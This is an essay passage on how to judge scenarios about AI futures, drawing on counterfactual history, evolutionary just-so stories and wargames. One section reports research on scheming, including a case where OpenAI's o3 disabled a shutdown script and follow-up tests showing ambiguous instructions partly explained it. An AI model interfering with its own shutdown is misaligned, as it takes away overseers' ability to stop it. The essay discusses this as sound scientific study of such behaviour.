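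A writer can learn more by asking how many other ways there are to achieve each step, as Gwern suggests. Some technologies have a bottleneck. Gwern's example is a proposed method of breeding human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. There is probably only one effective way to do that, so if the step fails, the method fails. Writing a whole genome from scratch has no such bottleneck, because chemists can join its building blocks in several ways.

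The story about China could reach the same conclusion without the theft, because something else could take its place, but not without the chips. A critic who wants to dispute the conclusion should therefore start with the chips, even if the theft is the least believable part of the story.

### Sets with several branches

A set of branching scenarios can include some of the alternatives that a single path has to leave out. The Centre for Future Generations drafted its scenarios year by year, and several share the same opening until an event separates them. The team had first assumed that an AI arms race between states would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the team wrote both endings.

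Several branches can all rest on the same assumption. The team reduced 25 candidate parameters to nine, choosing ones that were as independent as possible. It then ruled out any future in which the United States and China escalate their AI rivalry before AI can automate AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat the matter as a security priority until then. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. If governments instead start racing because they expect automated research, every arms-race branch in the set begins too late. A reader also can't calculate a branch's probability by multiplying separate probabilities for the nine parameters, because the rule makes one of them depend on another.

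The team considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it so that policymakers would take each one seriously. That suits an official who has to prepare for several futures, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's question about how large the risk is. Writing a single path allows more depth, because the writer can spend a whole scenario on details such as who builds the inspection equipment for one treaty.

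Writers can also collect routes by starting at the end. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) supposes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks which scenarios could have led there. Working backwards helps writers find paths they would never have reached chronologically, though it is a poor way to test them. A writer could list the routes backwards, then write each one forwards from the present and look for a step they share. In the example about China, all three stories would stop at the same point without chips.

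## Rules from counterfactual history for changing as little as possible

A writer can give every step of a scenario a sensible probability and still have invented the steps to suit the ending. Historians face the same temptation whenever they argue from something that never happened. Saying that the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War implies that if he had lived, the war would probably not have broken out, at least not then. Such a claim, called a counterfactual, has an antecedent (the change to the record) and a consequent (what would have followed).

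Archives don't record what would have happened if the past had been different, so historians and political scientists have argued over what makes one counterfactual more acceptable than another. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, compares the difficulties of judging counterfactuals to those of forecasting, since today's predictions later become counterfactuals.

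### Holding everything else fixed

The German sociologist Max Weber described the basic method in 1905. A historian alters one condition and asks what could have followed, given the other known facts and general knowledge of how people behave. Weber called such an outcome "objectively possible." The judgment rests on facts and general knowledge that other historians can dispute, not on how easily someone can picture the outcome.

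Weber also wanted as few changes as possible. Lebow's *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000) gives the reason: the more a historian changes people's values, goals and circumstances, the harder it is to predict what those people would do.

Changing only one thing is difficult, though. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the very close presidential election of 1960. He was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, so in 1962 he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba instead of ordering a blockade, as Kennedy did. But for the same reason, he would probably have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

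This story lacks what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. A background fact is cotenable with a change if the fact would still have held after the change. The story depends on both a Nixon presidency and the missiles, but the missiles probably would not have been there if Nixon had been president.

In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, Fearon (1991) observed that political scientists routinely appeal to imagined cases in which a supposed cause is absent, although the status of this method was unclear. He thought this turns disputes over which cause mattered more into disputes over which counterfactual story is more plausible.

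### The six criteria

By Levy's account, Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics*, were the first to turn such demands into a systematic set of rules. They had six criteria:

- Clarity: The historian says exactly what changes, what follows and what connects the two. Some historians think early public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. They need to explain who in the fourteenth century would have believed in quarantine and forced it on the merchants.
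- Logical consistency, or cotenability: The assumptions do not undercut one another. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the motor car sooner. Jon Elster replied that people who could build cars could also have built railways.
- Historical consistency, or minimal rewrite: The story changes as little of the known record as possible. To remove Ronald Reagan from the end of the Cold War, a historian should move John Hinckley's bullet a few millimetres, which is simpler than inventing a way for Reagan to lose the 1980 election.
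- Theoretical consistency: The links agree with well-established theories. Niall Ferguson argued that Germany might have avoided war in 1914 if it had built a larger army. Anyone who has studied arms races would expect France and Russia to enlarge theirs in response.
- Statistical consistency: The links agree with known frequencies. To work out Britain's losses in the First World War, Jay Winter used prewar life-insurance data to estimate how many people of each age would have died anyway.
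- Projectability: The generalisation behind the story also makes predictions that somebody can check in the real world. Cold War theories of Soviet expansionism failed here, because their supporters did not state them in a form that evidence could refute.

The criteria that appeal to theory and statistics are hard to meet. Lebow says that international relations has no generally accepted theories, so he asks only that historians state which ones they rely on. Levy would also accept documents and case studies where there are no statistics, since no data set can show whether a President Al Gore would have invaded Iraq. He adds that the consequent should follow soon after the antecedent, that historians should look for later events that might return history to its old course, and that they should test the story against the best rival story.

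### If the archduke had lived

Franz Ferdinand's survival would require only a very small change to the historical record. On 28 June 1914, an accomplice of Gavrilo Princip attacked the archduke and failed. Princip was lamenting this failure when the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, the archduke would probably have survived.

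Levy thinks the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed, and he draws a general rule from this. A rewrite changes history less the more probable the invented event was at the time and the less probable the real event was.

The claim still needs to be more precise. If Princip had missed the archduke but killed his wife, Sophie, Austria-Hungary would have had a grievance that it wouldn't have had if nobody had fired. "No war" could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and could apply to that summer or to the next several years.

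The story is strong for the summer of 1914. Austria-Hungary used the murder as its pretext for attacking Serbia, and without it the same ministers, armies and alliances would have had no obvious occasion for war that July. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken provide a little statistical support. They found that successful assassinations of leaders affect the likelihood of war while failed attempts do not, though Franz Ferdinand was only the heir to a throne.

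The story is much weaker by 1917. Lebow argues that Russia's growing power would by then have forced the German army to abandon the Schlieffen Plan, its design for a rapid attack on France, and adopt a defensive strategy that made war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had every reason to prevent it. Many historians, including Lebow, think that fear of a stronger Russia helped drive Germany to war in 1914, and that fear would have been greater in 1915 or 1916. Lebow's peaceful 1917 therefore has a cotenability problem, because it assumes that German leaders who were frightened enough to gamble on war in 1914 would have waited three more years.

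Another crisis could also have started the war. McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, made a similar point about the 1965 Vietcong attack on the base at Pleiku, which preceded American escalation in Vietnam. He said that Pleikus were like streetcars, because if you miss one, you can catch the next.

Extending the story to the 1930s, so that the archduke's survival also prevents Hitler's rise and the Holocaust, requires many more assumptions about German politics. Lebow illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately long chain in which Mozart lives to 65, founds a new artistic style that restrains Romanticism, and thereby prevents both world wars. Even if each link were 50 percent likely, a chain of five would be only about 3 percent likely.

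### Wishful thinking and miracles

The historian Richard Evans, cited by Levy, objects that "wishful thinking is everywhere in the world of historical counterfactual". Ferguson's account of a neutral Britain is open to this objection. He suggests that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union. But he gives no reason to expect any of the steps that Lebow says would have to come first: Germany defeats both France and Russia, runs the continent in a way that benefits its neighbours, wins their consent, fights no more wars in Europe, demands no more colonies and becomes a liberal country.

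Defenders of the method reply that historians cannot avoid counterfactuals, because nearly every claim about a cause contains one. E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, yet he also held that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him. If historians state their counterfactuals openly, others can at least challenge them.

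A careful counterfactual may turn out no better than what really happened. Frank Harvey studied Al Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers and the pressures on him, and concluded that if Gore had become president, he would probably have invaded Iraq too.

This only partly answers Evans. Levy and Lebow know the rules as well as anyone, and they still disagree about 1914. Applying the rules narrowed their disagreement to what German leaders would have done as Russia grew stronger, which historians can at least investigate. But a historian who prefers one ending can still choose the theory that leads to it. Imagining more endings doesn't make anyone neutral either, since the experts in Tetlock and Lebow's experiments came to believe in too many of them.

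Lebow, by contrast, worries that strict rules would exclude the most instructive questions. He defends miracle counterfactuals, Fearon's name for changes that could not plausibly have happened. John Mueller, for instance, asked whether the Cold War would have stayed peaceful without nuclear weapons. No small change would have prevented their invention, but the question tests the common belief that the weapons kept the peace. Epidemiologists similarly put unrealistic infection rates into a model of HIV to see which measures would slow its spread most. The political scientist Steven Weber adds that people who stay close to the historical record tend to vary only the factors they already understand.

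Levy accepts miracles for exploring the logic of a theory, but not for showing what caused a particular event. A miracle also doesn't make the rest of the scenario consistent. Mueller imagined a Cold War without nuclear weapons but kept the Cuban missile crisis in it. Lebow objects that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have had no reason to send conventional missiles to Cuba, because they could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one.

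### The present as a baseline

A scenario about the future has no historical record to change, so the nearest substitute is the present and the trends the writer expects to continue. Winter similarly projected prewar death rates through 1918. A departure is then any action or event that goes against those expectations. The writer has to state each departure, because readers cannot find it by comparing the scenario with a history book.

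The baseline is itself a forecast, so people can disagree about it even before anyone changes it. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. That was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he expects it sooner.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, found the whole scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and advises readers who do not expect superintelligence soon to oppose the plan and say so. For such readers, the scenario's biggest departure from reality comes before any government does anything unusual.

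### Whether a wise America is a small change

*AI 2040* states that its main departure is the rule that America acts wisely while its rivals behave believably. Astral Codex Ten puts this more strongly, writing that America "makes only good choices". The scenario predicts that China would accept the deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

The line between recommendation and prediction is less clear in the details. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts for the project, complained that readers cannot easily tell which events the writers want and which they included for realism. According to Zvi, Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

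The rule is one sentence long, but it covers every important American decision until 2040. In the Sarajevo example, the historian changes one turning and then lets everyone act in character, whereas *AI 2040* keeps the United States out of character for more than a decade, through several presidential elections. Many people in the United States can also block a decision. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear challenges, states influence construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent.

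This is a large rewrite by Levy's test of probability. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the writers gave a continued race at nearly full speed a 25 to 50 percent chance and their own plan 3 to 15 percent. The lower figures include the chance that China agrees, so the American part alone is somewhat more likely. The writers still think the invented event is less probable than the race it replaces, whereas the archduke's survival was more probable than his death.

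Levy also tests a change by asking why leaders passed over an option. Letting a stray message arrive is a small change, but having leaders choose an option they rejected because it cost too much or would hurt them politically is a large one. Friedman thinks the American case is of the second kind. China would want access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make.

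Such reasons can change, however. In the scenario, the president makes the offer after a series of alarming AI incidents and an election dominated by AI, so the offer has causes within the story. Zvi notes that the American government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, says the broad outline is close to what fairly competent governments would do. That standard is lower than making only good choices, but the American government may not meet it.

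The departure is therefore closer to Mueller's world without nuclear weapons than to a wrong turn in Sarajevo. Asking what would follow can still be useful, as with Mueller's question, but the answers deserve more confidence for 2029, when the deal begins, than for 2040, when humans hand control to AI systems.

A large departure must also be cotenable with the rest of the story. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government this alarmed about superintelligence would leave the AI companies in private hands when it has legal powers to take them over. A takeover would change much of the scenario, in which private companies keep training the models. The writers could answer that a wise government would refuse so much power, since one of the plan's aims is to keep power from being concentrated. But if they can decide what wisdom requires whenever a difficulty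 comes up, they can use the rule to remove any obstacle on the American side. Tetlock and Belkin's demand for clarity would require them to define wisdom beforehand.

China's expectations raise a similar problem. Realistic Chinese leaders wouldn't know that the writer had made America wiser, so they would judge it by its past conduct. They would remember the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which according to Astral Codex Ten barely lasted two years before the United States left it. They could use inspections to verify that America is complying now, but not that it will comply under the next president.

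Several smaller departures from reality would make the story easier to judge, because readers could check at each stage whether Congress, the courts and the companies were still behaving as they normally would. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass, because many Americans already want it, and that it would make a deal more likely. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. These versions contain more changes than *AI 2040*, but Lebow argues that several small, realistic changes can be more plausible than a single unrealistic one.

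## Untested stories and tested stories in the historical sciences

A historian who imagines the archduke's survival can check most of the surrounding events against documents. Biologists and geologists who study the distant past have only an outcome and a few remains, and they must fill long gaps with events nobody saw. In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called bad stories of this kind "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how animals came to look as they do. A just-so story fits the facts, but nobody has tested it against rival explanations.

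### The spandrels of San Marco

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) opens with the great dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. The dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on four arches gets four such spaces, and the artists at St Mark's made use of them. Each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents a biblical river. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the builders made the spaces for them.

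Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. These biologists divided an organism into traits and explained each trait as something natural selection had designed for a purpose. When one explanation failed, they proposed another purpose. For example, they first explained horns and antlers as weapons against predators, and later as symbols in the competition between males. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanation might well be right, but a biologist who always replaces one purpose with another never considers that a trait might have none.

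They gave the example of David Barash's experiment on mountain bluebirds. While the males of two pairs were away looking for food, Barash put a stuffed male near each nest. He did this once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the model fiercely and were aggressive towards their mates. They were much less aggressive towards both on the later visits. Barash reasoned that a male gains most from driving off a rival before the eggs are laid, when the rival could still father them, and he called his results consistent with evolutionary theory.

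Barash's results were equally consistent with a male recognising the model he had seen ten days earlier. Barash could have distinguished between the two explanations by showing other males the model for the first time after laying, but he didn't. When Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males did not attack their mates at any stage. Morton's team suggested that females might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove one away might not find another. With that addition, the theory could explain both males that attacked their mates and males that didn't.

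Gould and Lewontin listed five kinds of explanation that biologists were neglecting:

- Chance: A useful mutation usually disappears before it can spread. If it gives its bearers an advantage of *s*, its probability of spreading through the population is only about 2*s*, so about 98 in 100 mutations with a 1 percent advantage are lost.
- Side effects: *Tyrannosaurus* may have had tiny arms because its head and hind legs grew larger, and not because tiny arms were good for anything.
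- Selection without improvement: A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if there is only enough food for the same number of adults as before.
- Several equally good solutions: Land snails of the genus *Cerion* have evolved thick, white, squat shells on windy coasts by a dozen combinations of developmental routes. The route in any one place is an accident of history.
- Later use of something that was already there: Even if blushing helps people attract mates, that doesn't explain why blood is red.

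Adaptationists had good replies. Ernst Mayr argued in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983) that nobody can prove directly that chance produced a trait. Biologists can only rule out the alternatives, so they should try selection first and turn to chance for whatever selection can't explain. He added that physiologists had made progress for centuries by asking what an organ is for. Daniel Dennett attacked the cathedral example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that builders know other ways to fill the corners under a dome, so those in Venice may have chosen these smooth surfaces to have somewhere to put mosaics.

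Queller (1995) thought that Mayr and others had answered the paper's arguments effectively, and that it kept its appeal because it was a rhetorical masterpiece. Gould later described the paper as a critique of the idea that selection explains everything about organisms, not of natural selection. That leaves the two sides closer than their language suggests. Currie (2019), in *Simplicity, one-shot hypotheses and paleobiological explanation*, mentions a moderate position, methodological adaptationism, whose supporters start with selection because doing so is productive, whether or not selection turns out to be the answer. Mayr's rule works if the biologist is willing to stop at some point, but Morton's team continued after reaching a natural place to stop.

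The AI Futures Project's check on incentives carries the same risk, because an inventive writer can find an incentive behind almost anything an actor does. But a company might keep a safety team only because a founder hired one years ago, or release a model early because two departments failed to talk to each other. A writer who looks for an incentive first may never consider such explanations.

### How something could have happened

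Philosophers use the term "how-possibly explanation" for an account of how an event could have happened. Such an account rebuts the claim that the event was impossible. Showing that the event did happen that way requires evidence that favours this account over the others.

Gould and Lewontin retell a story from Francis Galton, who studied fingerprints in the nineteenth century. Galton told the philosopher Herbert Spencer that nobody knew where the patterns came from, although anatomists had dissected the fingers of unborn children to find out. Spencer said they should have started by asking what the ridges were for. He said the ridges obviously protected the delicate openings of the sweat glands between them, and he built a long and ingenious theory on this. Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges.

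Spencer's theory had no internal contradiction, and it failed on a fact that anyone with a magnifying glass could check. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, makes the general point that consistency is a condition for considering a hypothesis, not a reason to believe it. She proposes judging a narrative explanation in three ways:

- how much the proposed events change the likelihood of the outcome
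- how good the evidence is that those events occurred
- how good the evidence is that they caused one another

Spencer did well on the first standard, because glands that needed protection would have made ridges more likely. He had not investigated the second.

### The defence of storytelling

The philosopher Carol Cleland wrote that without empirical support, a narrative explanation is little better than a just-so story. Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* agrees that some narratives deserve this criticism, but argues that a good one helps scientists find the evidence it lacks.

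Their example is the Lewis chessmen, a hoard of 78 medieval pieces, mostly walrus ivory, found on a Scottish island in the nineteenth century. Nobody knows who carved them. The historian Nancy Marie Brown suggests Margret the Adroit, a carver whom an Icelandic saga mentions in connection with a bishop named Pall. There is good evidence that the pieces came from somewhere under Norwegian cultural influence and that Margret was working in Iceland in the early thirteenth century. Brown is guessing that Margret made them, but her guess gives people studying the chessmen their only reason to look at the fine ivory crozier from Pall's tomb. They can compare the styles of carving or analyse the ivory chemically.

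Currie and Sterelny call a guess of this sort productive speculation. Speculation is idle if it gives researchers nothing further to look for. Some interpretations of what Stone Age figurines meant to their makers are plausible, for instance, but it is hard to see how anyone could test them. In a productive example, one team guessed at the muscles of a sauropod, a long-necked dinosaur, and built a computer simulation to predict how it walked. The prediction agreed with fossil tracks, which would not have been relevant to the question without the simulation.

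Their second argument concerns coherence, which for them requires much more than avoiding contradiction. The 1883 eruption of Krakatoa wiped out life on the island, and life later returned. A story about how this happened can't have plant-eaters arriving before plants. Every early arrival must also have lived somewhere in the region, had a way across the sea and been able to survive on volcanic debris. As ecologists learn more about the region, they can rule out more stories. This doesn't really conflict with Farrell's view, because the stories are ruled out mostly by independent evidence about the setting, which a story could ignore and still be consistent.

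The palaeontologist Henry Gee is more pessimistic. He thinks fossils are so thinly scattered through time that anyone who links them as cause and effect is inventing a story to suit their prejudices. Currie and Sterelny concede that this is a danger, since people easily slip from liking a story to believing it, but they deny that the shortage of evidence is permanent.

The part of Currie and Sterelny's case that is most useful to scenario writers doesn't depend on fossil evidence. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis explained human cooperation with a series of mathematical models, each covering one ingredient, such as punishment or social norms. In their model of punishment, people punish cheats only when enough others nearby are willing to join in, which reduces the burden on each punisher. The model works on its own, but Currie and Sterelny asked where it would fit in a history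 that begins with ape-like ancestors. Punishment would have to come early, because it is supposed to make large-scale cooperation possible. But people who punish jointly need to signal to one another and coordinate, and those abilities probably evolved only in groups that already cooperated a great deal.

*AI 2040* found the same kind of fault when its treaty turned out to come before the inspection equipment it required. In both cases, each part looked reasonable on its own, and the problem appeared only when somebody put the parts in order.

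### Snowball earth and the giant dinosaurs

Currie's *Narratives, mechanisms and progress in historical science* calls a narrative about a past event simple if it names few causes and treats the event as an instance of a regularity. A complex narrative names many causes, and no single regularity covers them.

His example of a simple narrative is snowball earth. More than 600 million years ago, glaciers reached the sea near the equator. The geologist Joseph Kirschvink published a seven-paragraph explanation in 1992. According to a summary on the website *Snowball Earth*, an unusual amount of land lay in the middle and low latitudes, where it reflected more sunlight back into space than open sea does. When ice formed, the sea level fell and exposed still more land. Ice also reflects sunlight, so each advance cooled the planet further and led to the next. A reader who understands this feedback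 needs to know little else about the period. One rival explanation is that the Earth's axis once tilted so steeply that the tropics were colder than the poles, but this fails to account for major features of the glaciation.

A simple story can get the mechanism right but the timing wrong. Harvard SEAS's *A New Explanation for 'Snowball Earth'* reports that one of these freezes lasted 56 million years, far longer than standard climate models had predicted. Similarly, a scenario writer could be right that AI will speed up AI research but misjudge by many years how long the process will take.

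Explaining the size of sauropods required a complex narrative. The longest grew to about 30 metres, while the longest known land mammal reached 12. Currie's *Going Complex* describes four simple explanations and what happened to each.

| Proposed cause of gigantism | Result |
|---|---|
| Plants were poor in nutrients, so animals needed room to digest more of them | Experiments on plants like those sauropods ate found about as many nutrients as in modern ones |
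| The air contained more oxygen | Changes in oxygen do not match changes in sauropod size |
| A long neck let an animal reach more food without walking | Survives as part of a larger explanation |
| Huge bodies hold heat, which helps cold-blooded animals | Survives if sauropods were cold-blooded, which is disputed |

*Against Simple Stories* (Currie, 2015) sets out several more parts of the larger explanation. Sauropods did not chew, so they could have small heads, and a small head makes a long neck practical. They laid many eggs, so a small population of giants could recover from a bad season. Predators were becoming more dangerous, which favored sauropods that were too big to attack.

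Currie sees a pattern here in which scientists propose several simple stories, eliminate some by testing them, and combine the survivors. He defends simple stories that he expects to be false because each isolates one cause that researchers can investigate. A scenario in which rivalry between companies alone causes a disaster could be useful for the same reason. But his defence depends on the testing. If researchers had combined the four explanations of gigantism without testing them, the result would have contained two mistakes and looked more thorough than any one explanation.

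### Smoking guns and Turner's doubts

According to Cleland, scientists who study a past event propose several rival stories and test them by searching for a smoking gun, a trace that one story explains much better than the others do. In the best-known case, the extinction of the dinosaurs, a layer of iridium, grains of shocked quartz and an impact crater all point to a large object from space, though researchers still dispute how much of the extinction it caused. As Turner (2013) explains, Cleland contrasts this method with classical experimental science, which tests claims about regularities, such as the claim that iron expands when heated.

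She is optimistic because an event has many effects that spread out over time, so the present usually contains more than enough evidence to establish what happened. Currie notes in *Scientific Knowledge & the Deep Past* that, on her account, the present does not contain comparable evidence about the future.

Derek Turner is less hopeful even about the past. Scientists can neither observe extinct animals nor experiment on them, and if every dinosaur heart decayed, nobody can manufacture one. Similarly, once a ball has rolled to the bottom of a smooth bowl, nobody can tell where on the rim it started. Currie (2019), in *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, answers with Ben Jeffares's observation that a real bowl may have dust in it, and the ball would leave a trail. Scientists can also use new techniques to find evidence in old material. Turner (2015) himself discusses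 the fossil pigment structures that allowed scientists to go beyond educated speculation about dinosaur colours.

Turner also thinks Currie neglects the harm speculation can do. It can reinforce a belief people already hold without good evidence, and it can mislead the public about how much scientists know. Currie accepted the criticism and called this kind of speculation egregious. A possible example is the theory that humans killed off the mammoths and most other large animals of the last ice age. Humans probably did exterminate the moa, the giant birds of New Zealand, but the general theory may appeal to people partly because it fits their present opinion of their own species.

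Dresow adds that a community will put up with a very speculative hypothesis for some purposes. In 1984 several scientists proposed that an unseen star, Nemesis, caused mass extinctions at regular intervals. Many palaeontologists doubted it, but they took it seriously because a large set of fossil data appeared to show the regular intervals, and nothing on Earth could explain them. In 2011 Mark McMenamin proposed that a giant squid-like "kraken" had arranged the bones of marine reptiles in Nevada. No one had found a relative from that period longer than a metre, and to most observers the bones looked like an ordinary bonebed. The first hypothesis had an independent puzzle to solve, and the second had to invent one. (Dresow grants that the fame of the scientists behind Nemesis helped too.)

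Scenarios about superintelligence also introduce something nobody has seen, but rapid progress in AI is as well documented as any extinction, so they are closer to Nemesis than to the kraken. Turner's worry about misleading the public applies to them more directly. Currie suggests showing people where the evidence ends, as museums do when they colour the reconstructed bones of a skeleton differently from the real ones. Scenario writers could likewise mark the steps they guessed. Kokotajlo did not mark the steps he doubted in *What 2026 looks like*, so readers cannot tell which ones they are.

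### Explaining what a trained model does

People also tell just-so stories about AI systems that already exist. A model's behaviour emerges from a long process of adjustment, not from rules that developers write line by line. Researchers then try to work out why the finished model acts as it does.

Naomi Saphra, in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), compared researchers who study only the finished model with naturalists who knew nothing of evolution. Europeans once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being generous, until naturalists considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved and saw that the bird was being tricked. Saphra argued that a structure inside a model may likewise be left over from an earlier stage of training or be a by-product of something else. If so, a story about its present purpose will mislead. She recommended studying how models change during training,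 which is possible because developers can save copies along the way.

The same problem affects research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing that she saw water and then a bird. The paper argues that research on scheming is repeating the errors of the ape research by relying on anecdotes, attributing human motives too readily and lacking a clear theory of what it is testing.

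A dispute from the same year shows what better tests look like. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled a script about to shut it down while it worked on maths problems. One explanation was that o3 had learned to preserve itself. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told o3 that the shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and found that some still interfered.

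Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the kind of experiment Barash left out. They found an ordinary alternative explanation that made the same prediction, then changed the situation so that the predictions differed. AI researchers have less excuse than palaeontologists for skipping this step, since they can run the same model a thousand times.

A safety researcher could correctly reply to Summerfield and colleagues that some claims need only one good example. One clear case is enough to establish the how-possibly claim that a model can disable its off switch, whatever the motive. But the remedy depends on the motive. Clearer instructions will fix a misunderstanding, but they will do much less to stop a model that disables the switch to keep itself running. Scenario writers also need to know the motive, because they have to describe what a scheming future system would do next, and a confused system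 would act differently from a self-protective one.

### Stories about the future

A scenario set in 2032 has left no traces, so Cleland's smoking gun cannot exist for it. One feature of historical narratives, according to *Historicity and Explanation* (2019), is that people know them in retrospect. In place of a smoking gun, the writer of a scenario can use dated predictions and mechanisms that people can study now.

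A prediction is a good test only if rival stories disagree about it. Suppose someone thinks a fast scenario and a slow one are equally likely. (All of the figures here are invented.) The fast one gives a 95 percent chance that data centres will keep growing next year, and the slow one gives 90 percent. If they do grow, the probability of the fast scenario rises only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent.

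Now suppose the fast scenario gives a 60 percent chance that AI will speed up research by 50 percent by a certain date, and the slow one gives 10 percent. If this happens, the probability of the fast scenario rises to 0.60 / 0.70, or about 86 percent. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.40 / 1.30, or about 31 percent. A writer could therefore make many correct predictions and still have little evidence for the story, if most of those predictions resemble the one about data centres.

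Writers can also rescue a failed prediction by moving the date, much as Morton's team rescued a theory by supposing females were scarce. Sometimes the new date is justified, since a forecaster who gave 2027 as the most likely year already allowed for a later one. It helps to say beforehand which result would count against the mechanism and not only against the schedule.

The other way to test a story is to check its mechanisms, but an example from geology shows how this can mislead. In the nineteenth century, Charles Lyell held that the processes people see today also shaped the past, and at roughly the same rates. Geologists still need a weak form of the first idea, but the second has many exceptions. During the ice ages, huge lakes built up behind walls of ice in North America. When the ice melted, floods cut enormous valleys through the same kind of erosion that water causes today, but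 much faster.

Anyone can observe AI systems helping with AI research, so an AI scenario that includes this process describes something real. The rate it will reach in a takeoff is a guess, and evidence that the process exists is not evidence for that rate. A critic who assumes that the present rate will continue is also guessing.

Comparable cases can also help. Biologists use mammals such as badgers to understand kiwis, which also live in burrows, hunt at night and rely on smell. Currie notes that they first try to make sure the traits evolved independently, because related species might have inherited them from a common ancestor. A scenario writer who cites five arms treaties as evidence about a sixth should likewise ask whether the later ones copied the first, because copies provide much less evidence than agreements that different governments reached separately.

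Currie and Sterelny's argument from coherence gets weaker as a scenario goes on. Historians of Krakatoa can keep learning about the plants and animals that lived nearby in 1883. In a scenario's first year, the writer can similarly draw on known companies, laws and chip factories. By the eighth year, the writer has invented most of the setting in earlier chapters. An event in 2034 may fit the economy of 2033, but if the writer invented that economy, the fit shows only that the story is consistent, which Farrell says makes a hypothesis worth considering.

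By her three standards, a scenario writer can argue that the proposed events would make the outcome more likely, and can collect evidence that one kind of event causes another. The writer cannot collect evidence that the events occurred until the time when they are supposed to happen. Until then, nobody can rule out rival stories the way Hummel and colleagues ruled out poor nutrition, by testing plants, so a set of scenarios can grow for years without any being ruled out.

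The argument for productive speculation still holds when a story leads to something people can investigate today. An engineer who reads *AI 2040* can test whether an inspector could detect a hidden data centre, and a negative result would make the story less plausible long before 2029. No one can yet test its account of handing control to AI systems in 2040 in a comparable way.

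## Wargames: adding opponents, chance and friction

A scenario writer working alone decides what every actor does, so no actor can make a move that the writer hasn't thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped organise crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that even the most careful analyst cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Nobody can observe how Chinese leaders will behave in 2029, but the writer can ask someone else to play them, and an opponent who wants to win may think of moves the writer missed.

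In *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), Peter Perla defines a wargame as a model of conflict that uses no real forces, in which players on opposing sides make decisions that shape events and respond to them. In most wargames, an umpire also decides what each move achieves, the sides hide information from each other, and dice or some other source of chance play a part.

### A turn of Kriegsspiel

Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian officer, published the rules of Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") in 1824, developing a game his father had invented. The army used it to train officers. Each turn stood for two minutes of fighting and went roughly like this:

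1. The commanders write orders to their units, as they would in the field.
2. The umpire works out how long a messenger would need to deliver each order, and holds it back until then.
3. The umpire moves blocks representing the troops across a detailed map, as far as real troops could go in two minutes. Only troops that the enemy could see go on the shared map.
4. Where troops fight, the umpire throws a die and looks up the losses in a table.
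5. The umpire tells each commander only what that commander could have learned.

Suppose the Blue commander orders cavalry to seize a bridge, and a messenger needs six minutes to reach them. If each turn represents two minutes, the cavalry stay where they are for three turns. Red's infantry, hidden from Blue by a wood, reach the bridge first. An author writing the same battle would probably have written "the cavalry seized the bridge" without considering the messenger's delay or the hidden infantry.

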